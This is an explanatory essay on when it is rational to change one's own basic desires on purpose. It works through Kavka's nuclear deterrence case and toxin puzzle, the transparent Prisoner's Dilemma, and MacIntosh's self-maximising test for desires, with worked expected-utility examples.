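# Changing one's own desires on purpose: when it is rational, and by which desires it is judged

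## What are the hypnotist and pill cases, and why would anyone want different desires?

People usually decide what to do by looking for ways to get what they want, but sometimes wanting something makes it harder to get. Suppose a man asks a friend for a loan, and she hesitates because he is so fond of money. If he cared about money less, she would lend him some. He could try to hide his fondness, but a friend who knows him well will see through that, so he would have to change what he wants. The example comes from the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh's *Persons and the Satisfaction of Preferences* (1993), which also describes a player who would win more if he were less desperate to win. Since the late 1970s, philosophers have argued about whether it can be rational to change one's own desires on purpose, and they often imagine doing it with a hypnotist or a pill.

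A reason to keep or change a desire need not involve other people. In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) describes Kate, a writer whose strongest desire is that her books be as good as possible. The desire drives her to work until she collapses, and she is depressed for a while afterwards. Kate measures her interests by her happiness, but she still would not want the desire to weaken, because her work would then bore her. For both Kate and the borrower, a desire has effects beyond the acts it leads to, and those effects can be reason enough to want to keep it or be rid of it.

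### Desires, rankings and expected utility

Here, a desire is an attitude that disposes an agent to bring something about. Someone who wants tea is ready to put the kettle on, or to do whatever else she thinks will produce tea, unless a stronger desire or some obstacle stops her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes this action-based theory as the most widely held. Other philosophers identify a desire with a disposition to take pleasure in a thing, or with a belief that the thing is good. If desires were beliefs about what is good, a pill that changed a desire would change a belief, and believing something because the belief is useful looks like self-deception.

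The hypnotist and pill cases concern changes in basic desires. A basic desire, which many writers call a goal, is a desire for something for its own sake. An instrumental desire is a desire for something only because it helps to bring about something else. A student who wants good grades only to get into graduate school has an instrumental desire, and she will lose it if she learns that graduate schools ignore grades. Such changes are not puzzling. Strohmaier and Messerli (2023), in *Preference Change*, give the example of two lottery tickets. A person indifferent between them will want the left one on learning that it is the winner, but she wanted a winning ticket all along, and only her information has changed.

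These cases also depend on the distinction between reasons for wanting a thing and reasons for having that desire. A person's reasons for wanting a thing usually lie in its features, such as its taste or usefulness, but her reasons for having the desire may lie elsewhere. MacIntosh (1992), in *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality*, points out that one can therefore have an instrumental reason for a basic desire. It may be useful to want something for its own sake, even if the thing itself is useless.

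According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, to prefer one option to another is to find it more desirable or more worth choosing. A preference ranking orders an agent's desires so that she can compare her options. When outcomes are uncertain, she also needs to know how strongly she prefers one to another and how likely each is. Expected utility combines these strengths and probabilities. Strohmaier and Messerli give the example of someone wondering whether to apply to a university. Suppose she assigns a value of 20 to applying and getting in, −10 to applying and being rejected, and 0 to not applying. If her chance of acceptance is 40 per cent, the expected utility of applying is 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × (−10) = 2. This is higher than the 0 for not applying, so she should apply.

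On the standard theory, the values in such a sum come from the agent's desires at the time of choosing. If the same woman had come to loathe universities, she would assign different values and stay at home. A pill that changes desires changes the values in every later sum, which makes it unusually powerful.

### Three cases in which the wrong desires are expensive

The literature grew out of nuclear strategy. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Gregory Kavka (1978) considers a nuclear standoff between two superpowers from the side of one of them, nation N. N believes that only the threat of nuclear retaliation will keep its rival from attacking or using blackmail to dominate the world. The threat will very probably work if N means it. Bluffing is risky because leaks or espionage would probably expose it. So N must sincerely intend to retaliate if attacked.

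Suppose the rival attacks anyway. Deterrence has failed, and N cannot reverse that. Retaliation would kill many millions of innocent people, set back the world's economic recovery and perhaps add enough fallout to destroy the human race. N knows beforehand that it would have conclusive reasons not to retaliate. Kavka concludes that a rational and morally good agent cannot form the intention that would keep everyone safe. It would first have to become a different sort of agent, for example one that puts retribution above innocent lives.

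Kavka's reasons against retaliating are moral, though he grants that retaliation would at least punish the guilty leaders. MacIntosh restates the problem in terms of desires alone. In his version, N wants as little harm as possible to come to anyone. Intending to retaliate serves that desire, but retaliating would only add harm.

Kavka expects few real situations to meet his conditions, because bluffing is generally a promising option. He adds that writers on strategy often assert that nuclear deterrence works only if the defender really intends to retaliate. If they are right, the case is more realistic than it seems. If the intention deters an attack, N never has to act on it.

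Five years later, *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) described a case that removes that comfort. An eccentric billionaire offers a man a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, he intends to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make him painfully ill for a day but do no lasting damage. A reliable brain scanner will check for the intention at midnight, and if he has it, the money will be in his account by ten in the morning, hours before he is due to drink. He is free to change his mind after he gets the money and not drink the toxin.

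A man who plans to take the million and leave the vial alone does not intend to drink, and the scanner will detect that. He might try to resolve to drink, since a day of sickness is minor compared with a million. But by the afternoon the money will either be in his account or not, and drinking won't change that. He will have no reason to drink and a good reason not to, and he can see this tonight. Nor can he intend to drink now while planning to change his mind after midnight, because someone with that plan at most intends to intend. He can tell himself as midnight approaches that he will drink, but that is not the same as intending to.

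Kavka argues that people cannot form intentions at will, because intentions are dispositions to act that rest on reasons for the act. The million-dollar prize gives the man a strong reason to intend to drink, but he has no reason to actually drink. Reasons for acting constrain intentions much as evidence constrains beliefs, and nobody can believe something just because it would be convenient.

A case from Howard Sobel, discussed in Mintoff's *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?* (2002), suggests that a rational person can sometimes form an intention in return for payment. Someone will get a nickel immediately for now intending to hand over a red pencil in five minutes. Mintoff treats it as uncontroversial that a rational agent can do this. The case has the same structure as the toxin puzzle, except that the person has nothing against handing over a pencil. The man with the vial can't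 form the intention to drink because he has something against drinking.

The Prisoner's Dilemma puts two agents in this position at once. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation usually get the credit for the game, which they tried out on colleagues in 1950. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), police hold Tanya and Cinque in separate cells after a bank robbery. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the confessor goes free and the accomplice serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor can get only token sentences for possessing firearms. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the other prisoner, and confessing counts as defecting. The payoffs can be any four numbers in the right order; here a higher number is better, and Tanya's comes first.

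| | Cinque cooperates | Cinque defects |
|---|---|---|
| Tanya cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Tanya defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Cinque cooperates, Tanya gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If he defects, she gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better for her whatever he does, and the same holds for him. So both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

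In the ordinary game, neither player can influence the other's choice. That changes if the players are transparent, meaning that others can detect their desires and intentions, so bluffing fails. Parfit gives the example of a man whose car breaks down in the desert at midnight. He promises a stranger a large reward for a lift home, payable on arrival. But he never does what he believes will be worse for himself, and he cannot lie without blushing. Paying would be worse for him once he is home, so he knows he would not pay. The stranger can tell, so the man spends the night in the desert. He cannot simply decide to keep his word, because he cannot decide to do what he knows he will not do.

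David Gauthier, who tried to show that morality is rational for self-interested people, put transparent players into the Prisoner's Dilemma. In *Preference's Progress*, MacIntosh (1991) explains that the players first amend their characters, then inspect each other, then choose separately, and never meet again. If Tanya comes to the inspection with her original desires, Cinque sees that she will defect, and he defects too. If each comes wanting to cooperate with a partner who wants the same, each sees this in the other, and they get 2 apiece. But once Cinque has chosen to cooperate, Tanya's character can no longer influence him, and by her original desires she would now do better to defect and get 3. If she can foresee that she will defect, Cinque can foresee it too.

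No one assumes that people are fully transparent, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that they are at least "translucent". It also suggests that firms or countries could be easier to read than individuals, because they may have to deliberate in public.

MacIntosh calls all of these paradoxical choice situations, in which intending to do something serves the agent's present desires but doing it does not. Kavka had already described how they arise. A deliberately formed intention is the end of one act, forming the intention, and the start of another, doing what is intended. Usually it makes no difference which act one considers, but in these cases the agent benefits from forming the intention and would lose by carrying it out.

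The cases differ in how likely the agent is to suffer the downside. N suffers it only if deterrence fails. The man with the vial will be sick tomorrow if he really does intend to drink and nothing changes. Tanya gives up the 3 that comes from cheating a cooperator, but she would not get it anyway as long as Cinque can read her.

MacIntosh writes, "To get what you want, you must change what you want." If a rational agent can intend only what it sees reason to do, and its reasons come from its desires, then an agent that needs to intend something its current desires give it no reason to do must first acquire different desires.

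### What changes once the hypnotist is allowed

The man with the vial thinks of hiring a hypnotist to implant the intention, but the billionaire's contract rules this out, along with forgetting the relevant facts and other such gimmicks. Kavka needs the exclusion because he is asking whether someone can form an intention simply because having it would bring a reward. If the man could use a hypnotist, he would get his million and the case would leave that question unanswered.

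Without the ban, the problem is different. People have no trouble intending to swallow a pill for its effects. The benefits come from swallowing it, so the reasons for intending to swallow it are also the reasons for swallowing it. Changing one's desires by such means, here called an arranged change, is an act like any other, with a price, some chance of failure, side effects and other consequences. MacIntosh also thinks that a rational agent's desires could change directly, just from seeing that the new ones would be beneficial. That is much more contentious, and the pill cases do not depend on it.

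MacIntosh mentions slower methods than pills, such as reward conditioning, hypnotherapy and keeping the right or the wrong company. Parfit notes that changing one's work, moving house, reading certain books or having children can predictably alter a person's motives. Kavka discusses a reeducation program for the agent who must deter an attack. He compares such an agent to a lazy but ambitious student who enrols at a fine college hoping to pick up the habits of harder-working classmates. The student treats himself as material for outside influences to shape, which is odd, as Kavka says, but not rare.

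To earn the million, the man needs a pill that makes him want to drink for its own sake, and want this more than he wants to avoid being sick. A desire to drink merely as a means to the money would lapse when the money arrived. He must also expect the effect to last until the afternoon. If he knew it would wear off by breakfast, he would expect not to drink, and he could no more intend to drink than he could before. For N, the corresponding desire is to retaliate if attacked, and it must be stronger than the desire to keep harm to a minimum. For Tanya, it is to cooperate with anyone who would cooperate with her because she has this desire. Once she has it, the numbers in the table measure what she wanted when she took the pill, not what she wants now.

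A drawback peculiar to these devices is that the agent must consider what it may later do. Kavka contrasts a driver who risks a fatal accident by speeding a sick passenger to hospital with a mild-mannered youth who risks becoming someone who kills on purpose by joining a violent street gang. An agent that takes a pill in order to want retaliation knowingly runs the same kind of risk as the youth.

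Other devices that could win the million or deter the attack are easy to confuse with the pill. Before the man's daughter, a lawyer, reads out the contract, his son, a Pentagon strategist, suggests that he promise someone who will never release him that he will drink, sign an agreement to give all his assets to the political party he likes least if he doesn't, or hire a hitman to kill him if he doesn't. Such arrangements change incentives but not basic desires. The man would dislike nausea as much as ever, but he would drink because not drinking had become worse.

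N might instead hand the decision to a machine programmed to retaliate automatically. N's desires would again stay the same, but N would have no choice left to make. MacIntosh thinks that an irrevocable disposition to cooperate, in a player whose desires have not changed, would be no better, because it would make her cooperate without giving her any reason to. Kavka lists hired avengers and automatic machines alongside a more disquieting agent, the defender's own altered future self. MacIntosh insists that the altered self differs from the machine, because it retaliates willingly and sees reason to.

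A drug might also damage the agent's reasoning, like the one Parfit imagines a man taking to make himself immune to a robber's threats. The man may still love what he loved before, but his actions no longer follow from it. Someone who takes the desire-changing pill can still weigh chances and consequences as well as ever, but ranks outcomes differently. In a footnote, Kavka considers damaging one's own reasoning in his deterrence case and judges it less likely to succeed than trying to change one's values. Real methods will not always affect only desires or only reasoning. A few years in a gang, for example, could alter both a young man's goals and his judgement.

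Parfit imagines learning that he is fatally ill and paying a hypnotist to make him believe he is healthy. The hypnotist must also make him forget the visit, because if he remembered why he had the belief, he would know it was false. A desire seems not to require this forgetting. The man who has taken the pill can remember why he wants to drink the toxin and still want to drink it, at least if desires are dispositions to act and not opinions about what is good.

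### Three questions about the pill

Even if taking the pill would get the man the money, whether to take it is a separate question from whether to drink the toxin. He must decide about the pill tonight, with the desires he has now. He wants the money, dislikes being sick, and has no desire to drink toxin.

People who agree that the man should take the pill can still disagree about whether he should drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. By then the money is in the bank and he wants the toxin. Drinking it is the best thing he can do according to his new ranking, but would only bring a day of pointless illness according to last night's. Gauthier held that if it is rational to acquire a disposition, it is rational to act on it. Parfit (2001) argues that it can be rational to acquire a disposition and still irrational to act on it. MacIntosh agrees with Gauthier that the man should drink, but thinks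 the new desires justify it by themselves.

If taking the pill is ever rational, no strict rule can require an agent to keep all its desires. But it might still be true that rational agents tend to keep their basic desires, because keeping them helps to fulfil them. MacIntosh, who goes further than most in defending changes of desire, accepts something close to this. He says that most desires advance their own fulfilment, since a rational agent tries to bring about what it desires.

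## By one's present desires, when is it rational to take the pill?

MacIntosh's argument for changing one's desires starts from the premise that a choice is rational if no alternative would better serve the desires the agent has when choosing. In a paradoxical choice situation, having different desires would serve the agent's present desires better than keeping them would. So if the agent can choose to have different desires, that is the rational choice.

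The first premise is the standard theory of expected utility. The second is that, in these cases, N wants as little harm as possible, and there would probably be less harm if N were willing to retaliate. Someone who accepts both premises can hardly object to N's taking a pill, since that is an act like any other.

MacIntosh argues for the stronger conclusion that people's desires can be rationally criticised by the standard of those same desires. He says that philosophers since Hume have seen no rational basis for criticising what people want. But if modifying N's hatred of harm would prevent more harm, then by the standard of that hatred N is irrational to keep it unmodified. *Retaliation Rationalized* (MacIntosh 1991) concludes that a theory of rationality should determine what an agent ought to prefer, given its current preferences, before determining what the agent ought to do.

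MacIntosh finds brief earlier versions of the idea in a 1974 paper by the economist Amartya Sen, in Kavka's paper on deterrence and in David Lewis's *Devil's Bargains and the Real World* (1984). He adds that Howard Sobel had mentioned it sceptically and that Edward McClennen may have held something similar about the Prisoner's Dilemma. On his reading, Kavka and Lewis rejected the idea. He also warns against confusing his proposal with Sen's. Mark Peacock's *Conclusion*, a chapter on Sen's critique of self-interest, describes Sen's idea of an "as-if ranking". Players who follow a moral rule act as if they had different preferences, and if they all do so, they satisfy their true preferences better. MacIntosh's players change their true preferences, so they act on the preferences they actually have.

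### When one set of desires is better than another

In 1993 MacIntosh stated his test exactly. Call the agent's present desires P. They are rational only if there is no other set, P*, that the agent could have and that would be more likely to bring about what P aims at, in P's own order of preference. A set that passes is self-maximising. In terms of expected utility, P passes if

EU_P(having P) ≥ EU_P(having P*), for every alternative P*.

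The subscript means that the values on both sides come from P, so how pleased the agent would be by the standards of P* does not affect either side.

MacIntosh illustrates the test with two people, one who has many marbles and another who has none and wants as many of them as possible. The owner is tired of guarding the marbles and offers to hand over five if the other person comes to want exactly five. Someone who wants exactly five won't steal more, so the owner would no longer need to guard the rest. If the other person declines, he gets nothing.

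Here P is the desire for as many marbles as possible, and P* is the desire for exactly five. A person gets no marbles if he has P and five if he has P*. Five is better than none judged by P, so P fails the test and he should give it up. P* passes, since having it gets him the five marbles he would then want.

This result assumes that the would-be thief gets nothing if he declines. Suppose instead that he had a one in ten chance of getting away with 60 marbles. If each marble matters as much to him as the last, keeping his old desire would be worth six marbles on average, which is more than the five he is offered, so he should decline. The original example also assumes that he will still want the five marbles when they arrive. In MacIntosh's harsher version he will not, which raises the separate problem of whether desires one will have later should count now.

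By one's present desires, it is not rational to adopt new desires just because they are easier to satisfy. If the person without marbles came to want none, he would have everything he wanted, but he would still have no marbles, which is the worst result by the desire he has when he chooses. Several readers of MacIntosh's early drafts asked why someone in the Prisoner's Dilemma shouldn't similarly come to regard having cooperated, or having defected, as the crowning achievement of his life. MacIntosh answers that utility is only a measure of what rational agents want and how much, not a substance they try to accumulate. The prisoner wants less time in jail, and coming to love his sentence would not make it shorter.

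Kavka, who refereed one of the papers, asked whether the proposal was a form of stoicism. MacIntosh replied that a stoic gives in to what he cannot alter, whereas his own advice is to "change the world by changing your values". The marble owner, for example, hands over five marbles he would otherwise have kept. If a change of desire affects nothing the agent already cares about, the agent has no reason under this test to make it.

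### The deterrence case in numbers

Suppose that an attack on N would do 100 units of harm and that retaliation would add 50. N gives equal weight to harm to anyone. If N has no desire to retaliate, its rival can see this and is certain to attack. If N has the desire, the chance of an attack falls to 1 in 100, and N will retaliate if the attack comes.

Without the desire, the expected harm is 1 × 100 = 100. With it, the expected harm is 0.01 × (100 + 50) = 1.5. The desire therefore reduces the expected harm by 98.5 units, and N should take the pill if its drawbacks total less than that, including the price, the side effects and any harm the new desire would do in other situations.

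More generally, let p be the chance of an attack without the desire and q the chance with it. Let A be the harm of an attack, R the further harm of retaliation and c the cost of the change. Taking the pill is better than leaving things as they are if

(p − q) × A > q × R + c.

The left side is the harm the desire prevents by making an attack less likely. The right side is the risk of having to carry out the threat, plus the cost of the pill. If the pill works only some of the time and is harmless when it fails, N should multiply the net saving by the pill's chance of working before comparing it with the cost. In the example, a pill that works one time in ten is worth up to 9.85 units.

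Kavka gave two versions of a condition like this one in words. In 1978 he required that retaliation do roughly as much harm as the attack, or less. In his later book, *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, he required that the probabilities and amounts of harm together substantially favour having the intention. The later version is closer to the inequality, which doesn't require the two harms to be similar in size. With the chances in the example and a free pill, N should take it as long as retaliation would do less than 9,900 units of harm, or 99 times as much as the attack. But Kavka also allowed that fallout from retaliation might wipe out the human race. If that is a real possibility, R could well exceed 9,900, and a 1 in 100 chance of having to retaliate would be too high.

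The same figures give a defender who already has the vengeful desire a reason not to take a pill that removes it, since expected harm would rise from 1.5 to 100. Kavka, who was concerned with morality, concludes that it can be wrong for a partly corrupt agent to reform.

In his own example, MacIntosh reaches the right answer by a faulty method. He assumes that wanting to retaliate brings a 0.99 chance of saving 100 units and a 0.01 chance of suffering 100. The expected value is 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 100 = 98, though he prints 97.9. He compares this with 50, the harm that N avoids by not retaliating, and concludes that N should acquire the desire.

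The two figures belong to different times. Holding back avoids 50 units of harm only once an attack has happened, whereas the 98 is what N can expect beforehand, while deterrence may still work. Refusing the new desire before any attack makes the attack certain rather than gaining N 50 units. MacIntosh defends the comparison by saying that N cannot both want to retaliate and refrain if attacked. That shows that N has to choose, but it doesn't make the two amounts comparable. He also counts only 100 units of harm when N is attacked and retaliates, although retaliation alone was supposed to cause 50. Measured from before the attack, with all the harm included, the comparison is between 100 units without the new desire and 1.5 with it, which supports his conclusion better than the figures he gave.

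MacIntosh answers the natural objection that N, who hates harm, already has a reason not to want to retaliate, because retaliation is harmful. He grants this, but points out that N is averse to retaliation only because of the harm it causes, and satisfying an instrumental desire is worth nothing apart from the basic desire it serves. The expected harm of retaliating, which is 0.01 × 50, or half a unit, therefore already accounts for N's aversion in full, and it would be a mistake to count the aversion again as an independent objection.

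### The smallest change that works

Many different desires would let N satisfy the inequality. For example, N could come to love harm, which would make a rival hesitate to attack. But N would then do harm in peacetime too, which is bad by its present desires. The agent in Kavka's example, which values retribution above innocent lives, is less extreme, but it might also behave badly in situations unrelated to deterrence.

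MacIntosh says that the revision must be the "minimum mutilation required", because most desires help to bring about what they are desires for. N's hatred of harm helps to prevent harm in nearly every situation N will face, and fails only where N's rival can exploit it. So N should look for desires that change how it acts only in those situations. Similarly, the man in the toxin puzzle shouldn't acquire a taste for nausea. He should keep avoiding all nausea except the kind he had to commit himself to in order to win the million.

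A simple desire to retaliate if attacked is broader than N needs. Suppose N acquires it, the rival attacks anyway, and N then learns that the rival would have attacked whatever N wanted. Retaliating would be pointless, and N couldn't even justify it as part of a reasonable gamble, because there was never anything to gain against this rival. But N now wants to retaliate against whoever attacks it, so it will.

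MacIntosh's remedy is to build the exception into the desire. N should want to retaliate if its readiness to do so would have deterred the attacker, and otherwise want as little harm as possible. By deterring, he means lowering the chance of an attack, so a rival that N's readiness made 99 per cent less likely to attack counts as deterred even if it attacks. N needs to judge whether its attacker was deterrable by what it believes when it is about to retaliate, not by what it believed when it took the pill. Otherwise it could not act on the discovery that the attack was inevitable.

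In the numerical example, suppose half of the remaining 1 in 100 chance of attack comes from a rival that would attack whatever N wanted. If N can recognise such a rival, the expected harm with the narrower desire is 0.005 × 100 + 0.005 × 150 = 1.25, instead of 1.5. A rival that responds to threats still faces the same retaliation, so N loses no deterrence.

That last step relies on MacIntosh's stipulation that the enemy cannot help being either locked in or sensitive to threats. A real rival might well try to seem locked in, for example by announcing that its missiles will launch automatically. If N could not see through this, the exception for locked-in attackers would encourage the rival to attack, and the smallest change that works might be the broader desire.

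The change in N's desires also has to be large enough. Lewis objects that acting on an implanted desire that does not fit with the rest of what a person wants is rational only in a minimal sense, because it fulfils that desire without serving the person's desires as a whole. MacIntosh agrees that just adding a wish to retaliate would not be enough. N has to revise its ranking so that, after an attack by a deterrable rival, retaliation comes above everything else, including minimizing harm. This ranking also matters for deterrence, because a rival that can read N's desires would have little to fear from a wish to retaliate if N's desire to minimize harm would overrule it.

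One might still doubt that such a ranking makes sense, since whatever the man dislikes about being sick on other days will be there tomorrow afternoon. MacIntosh answers that the man has different attitudes to different packages. One is nausea by itself, and the other is nausea together with an intention to bring it on and a million dollars for having that intention. He treats like cases alike, and would drink again if the billionaire repeated the offer. This shows that the new ranking is consistent, but almost any exception can be made consistent by describing it as a different package. The reason to prefer this exception to the others is that the man gets a million dollars for having it.

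### Why the new desire outlives its purpose

To prevent harm, N takes on the desire to retaliate. If the rival attacks anyway, the desire has failed to prevent harm, and one might expect it to lapse, as an instrumental desire would. But a rival who expected it to lapse would have no reason to fear retaliation.

MacIntosh replies that N's reason for acquiring the desire is instrumental, but the desire itself is basic. Philosophers have usually recognised three reasons for wanting a thing: it is objectively good, it has a feature one already likes, or it would help to bring about something one already wants. MacIntosh adds a fourth, that wanting the thing might help to bring about something one already wants. N has only this fourth reason. Wanting to retaliate will reduce harm, but retaliation itself won't, and it has no feature that N used to like.

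Retaliation was never a means to anything for N, so N's desire for it can't depend on its being useful. N will therefore still want to retaliate after the attack that this desire failed to prevent.

In his referee's report, Kavka objected that this leaves desires without any foundation. If the only reason to have a desire is that it serves an earlier one, and the only reason to have the earlier one is that it serves one earlier still, it is hard to see why fulfilling any of them should matter. Kavka thought that basic desires must somehow be grounded in features of the things desired.

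MacIntosh denies that a basic desire needs a reason behind it. If someone has a basic desire for something, that thing already matters to them. People are born with some of their desires, so they can't have reasoned their way to those from other desires. One person may be born wanting to eat chocolate and another wanting to eat anything but chocolate. Both are reasonable as long as neither would get more of what they want by having a different desire. An agent needs a reason only when it changes its desires, and its existing desires can provide that reason.

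This meets the charge of a regress, but it also shows how little the theory restricts what an agent may desire. The theory gives N advice that most people would find at least intelligible, because the advice starts from a hatred of harm. It would give the same kind of advice to an aggressor that wanted as much harm as possible and could do more of it by first becoming trustworthy. Kavka's complaint that desires should fit the worth of their objects applies to this lack of restriction, and showing that the regress stops does not answer it.

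### An agent that would rather not change

So far N has cared only about harm, but many agents also care about what sort of agent they are. A man may think that being true to himself means keeping his present values, or he may hold a moral principle that forbids corrupting his own character.

MacIntosh does not regard such people as counterexamples. Their reluctance to change is itself a desire, so it counts along with their others. If it is strong enough, changing no longer serves their present desires, and they are not in a paradoxical choice situation. MacIntosh says that this happens when the desire not to change is at least as strong as the agent's other desires. The inequality allows a more exact answer. N's reluctance counts against taking the pill, so N should refuse a pill with no other drawbacks if it minds changing more than it minds 98.5 units of harm. For the man with the vial,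 the reluctance would have to outweigh the benefit of a million dollars minus the harm of a day of sickness. When less is at stake, a mild attachment to one's present character may be enough to make refusing rational.

Kavka thinks that most people regard keeping one's virtue as a special duty, which they do not simply weigh against other duties. But if someone refuses to corrupt himself and lets the disaster happen, Kavka writes, we might respect his love of virtue yet suspect him of caring too much about his own purity and too little about other people. If he does corrupt himself to prevent the disaster, we might wonder whether he was so virtuous to begin with. Kavka suspects that we most admire someone who sincerely tries to corrupt himself and fails.

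MacIntosh offers two diagnoses of an agent who wants as little harm as possible and also wants never to become less averse to harm. The first is that the agent isn't in the dilemma, because its own desires rule out the change. The second is that the agent is irrational because its desires are incompatible: the desire to minimize harm supports the change, and the desire to stay averse to harm rules it out. Which diagnosis is right depends on how the agent ranks the two desires. If it would keep its aversion however much harm resulted, or up to some definite amount of harm, its desires are consistent and it knows what to do. It is irrational only if it ranks each desire above the other.

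MacIntosh has therefore not shown that every rational agent in N's position should take the pill. An agent may want to stay as it is, and he has no argument that it should give up this desire, since changing would not help it stay the same. He does say that a rational agent need not have this desire. The standard theory does not require N to treat the loss of its present desires as bad in itself.

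### When others may not notice the change

For most of these cases MacIntosh assumes transparent agents, and he says that revising one's desires is justified if those desires can influence what others do. His self-maximising test does not itself require anyone to notice the change. The player who would win more if he were less desperate to win may play better when he is calmer, whether or not his opponent can tell. But N's pill works only by changing what N's rival does. If the rival doesn't detect the change in N's desires, it will attack just as it would have before, and N will then cause an additional 50 units of harm.

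Suppose the rival detects N's new desire with probability d and is certain to attack if it doesn't. The chance of an attack after N takes the pill is then 1 − 0.99d, and the expected harm is 150 × (1 − 0.99d). If the chance of detection is one half, the expected harm is about 76, which is less than the 100 expected without the pill. If it is one fifth, the expected harm is about 120 and N should not take the pill. If the pill is free, it is worth taking when the chance of detection is above about 34 per cent.

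But an agent whose desires are hard to read can also bluff. Lewis points out that the case is not paradoxical if pretending, or some other method, would work just as well. Suppose that a bluff has an even chance of being believed, and that a rival who believes it has the same 1 in 100 chance of attacking. The expected harm of bluffing is then 50.5, because N won't retaliate if the bluff fails. The pill does better only if its chance of detection is above 67 per cent. A sincere threat has to be more convincing than a bluff to be worth making, because an agent that means its threat will do more harm if the threat fails.

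The comparison is very different if N is perfectly transparent, because no one would believe the bluff. Even a bluff that worked 99 per cent of the time would do slightly worse than a pill that was no burden to take and whose effects the rival was sure to notice. But if taking the pill is a burden equal to 20 units of harm, the total harm is 21.5, and a bluff that the rival believes four times in five does slightly better, at 20.8.

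Kavka adds that N usually doesn't have to choose between bluffing and trying to acquire the desire. It can bluff while it tries, and carry on bluffing if it fails. Suppose that the bluff has an even chance of success, and that N has a one in ten chance of changing its desires in a way that its rival will notice. Trying then lowers the expected harm from 50.5 to 0.1 × 1.5 + 0.9 × 50.5 = 45.6. So an attempt that will probably fail is still worth making if the attempt itself does N no more than 4.9 units of harm and doesn't give the bluff away.

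## Can a desire be taken up because having it pays, without a pill or a hypnotist?

N may not need a pill, because perhaps seeing that a desire to retaliate would prevent an attack is enough to make a rational agent want to retaliate. MacIntosh thinks it is, but Kavka disagrees. The disagreement matters most in the toxin puzzle, because the billionaire's contract rules out hypnotists and similar gimmicks. If the man's desires can change only with outside help, he can't win the million under the rules.

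### Why gritting one's teeth does not work

Kavka imagines someone in N's position who simply pledges to himself that he will retaliate. Kavka accepts that this would be a way of trying to form the intention, and that a few exceptional people may be able to give themselves dispositions by pledging. But the resulting intentions would not be rational, because they would come from the pledge and not from the person's reasons for the act.

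People sometimes intend things for no reason, such as walking home by a different street, and nobody thinks them irrational for it. Kavka grants this, but the walker has no reason to avoid the other street, whereas N knows of overwhelming reasons not to retaliate.

Pledging does help one unusual sort of person. In the toxin puzzle, Kavka mentions people who take pride in never releasing themselves from a promise to themselves. Such a person could promise himself to drink the toxin and then expect to do it, because he already cares about keeping such promises. The promise gives him a reason to drink that the man with the vial doesn't have.

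On Kavka's view, N wants to intend to retaliate because the intention deters. It accepts some risk of having to act on the intention, but it may have no desire at all to retaliate. To form that intention, N must start a process that acts on N from outside, such as the reeducation program.

### Being paid to believe, intend or want

Suppose someone offers a woman a million dollars to believe that it rained yesterday. The money is a reason to have the belief, but it isn't evidence of rain, and she can't form the belief in response to it. The worry about changing desires directly is that, in the same way, the benefits of having a desire can't produce it, and can only make someone wish to have it and perhaps look for a pill.

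Some philosophers hold a strict version of this view about intentions, that a person deliberating about whether to intend something can respond only to reasons for doing it. Rudy-Hiller (2019), in *So why can’t you intend to drink the toxin?*, thinks this is too strict. A person torn between two plans for next week might settle on one tonight so that she can stop thinking about it and finish some urgent work. She is responding to a benefit of having an intention. But Kavka's own principle requires only that she also see some reason to carry out the plan she picks, and she presumably does, whereas the man with the vial expects to have no reason to drink.

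Mele (1992), in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, describes someone who can still win the million. A curse makes Ted drink any vial of toxin he comes across, and he controls only whether he drinks it intentionally. His intentions also last until he finds a sufficient reason to revoke them. He will be sick tomorrow whatever he intends, so intending to drink does him no extra harm, and tomorrow he will have no reason to change his mind. Yet he has no reason to drink either. Mele concludes that other people can't form the intention because they believe they won't even try to drink. Rudy-Hiller traces this belief to their belief that they will have no motive that could explain drinking intentionally. Ted can expect to have such a motive, although nothing justifies his drinking.

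On either account, wanting to drink would solve the ordinary man's problem, because the desire would be a motive to drink and he could expect to act on it. The remaining question is whether the prospect of a million dollars can make him want to drink.

### MacIntosh's case for direct change

MacIntosh thinks that a fully rational agent's desires would change when it saw that others would serve it better, in the same way that beliefs ordinarily change. He calls a change of attitude direct if seeing that it is appropriate is enough to bring it about, and voluntary if it happens because the person wants it to. Ordinary changes of belief are direct but not voluntary. For example, someone who hears rain on the roof believes that it is raining without choosing to. So MacIntosh doesn't claim that people can want things just by deciding to. Asking how the rational agent gets itself to have the new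 desire would be as odd as asking how the listener gets herself to believe that it is raining.

Howard Sobel objected that an argument for wanting something is not an argument for the thing itself. If someone shows N that wanting to retaliate would be useful, N should respond by wishing that it wanted to retaliate, and it might never get beyond the wish. MacIntosh compares this with truth, since an argument that the belief in rain is true is also an argument that it is raining. He admits that a desire can seem worth having when its object is not worth wanting, but he claims that in a paradoxical choice situation, an argument that wanting to retaliate is preferable is also an argument that retaliating is preferable.

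This is the weakest step in MacIntosh's case. The belief that it is raining can't be true unless it is raining, but wanting to retaliate can be useful to N even though retaliating is not. His fallback is that if he has shown only that the desire would be useful, then N needs conditioning or something like it, and should include the downsides of that in its calculation.

MacIntosh's better argument is that a direct change of desire breaks no rule. Someone who managed to believe, for money, that it was raining would have a belief her evidence didn't support. If no comparable standard applies to desires, there is nothing wrong with acquiring one because it is useful. To see whether such a standard exists, MacIntosh goes through several accounts of where basic desires come from.

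One account traces basic desires to heredity and conditioning. People are born wanting food, and come to like the dinner bell for itself because they associate it with food. Reasoning plays no part in this, so if all basic desires arise this way, direct change is impossible, though N could still arrange to be conditioned. According to another account, people acquire a basic desire for something new only when they notice that it has properties they already like. MacIntosh replies that this confuses the desire with one possible reason for acquiring it. A person who wants a thing for its own sake wants it for what it is, but she might have come to want it for some other reason.

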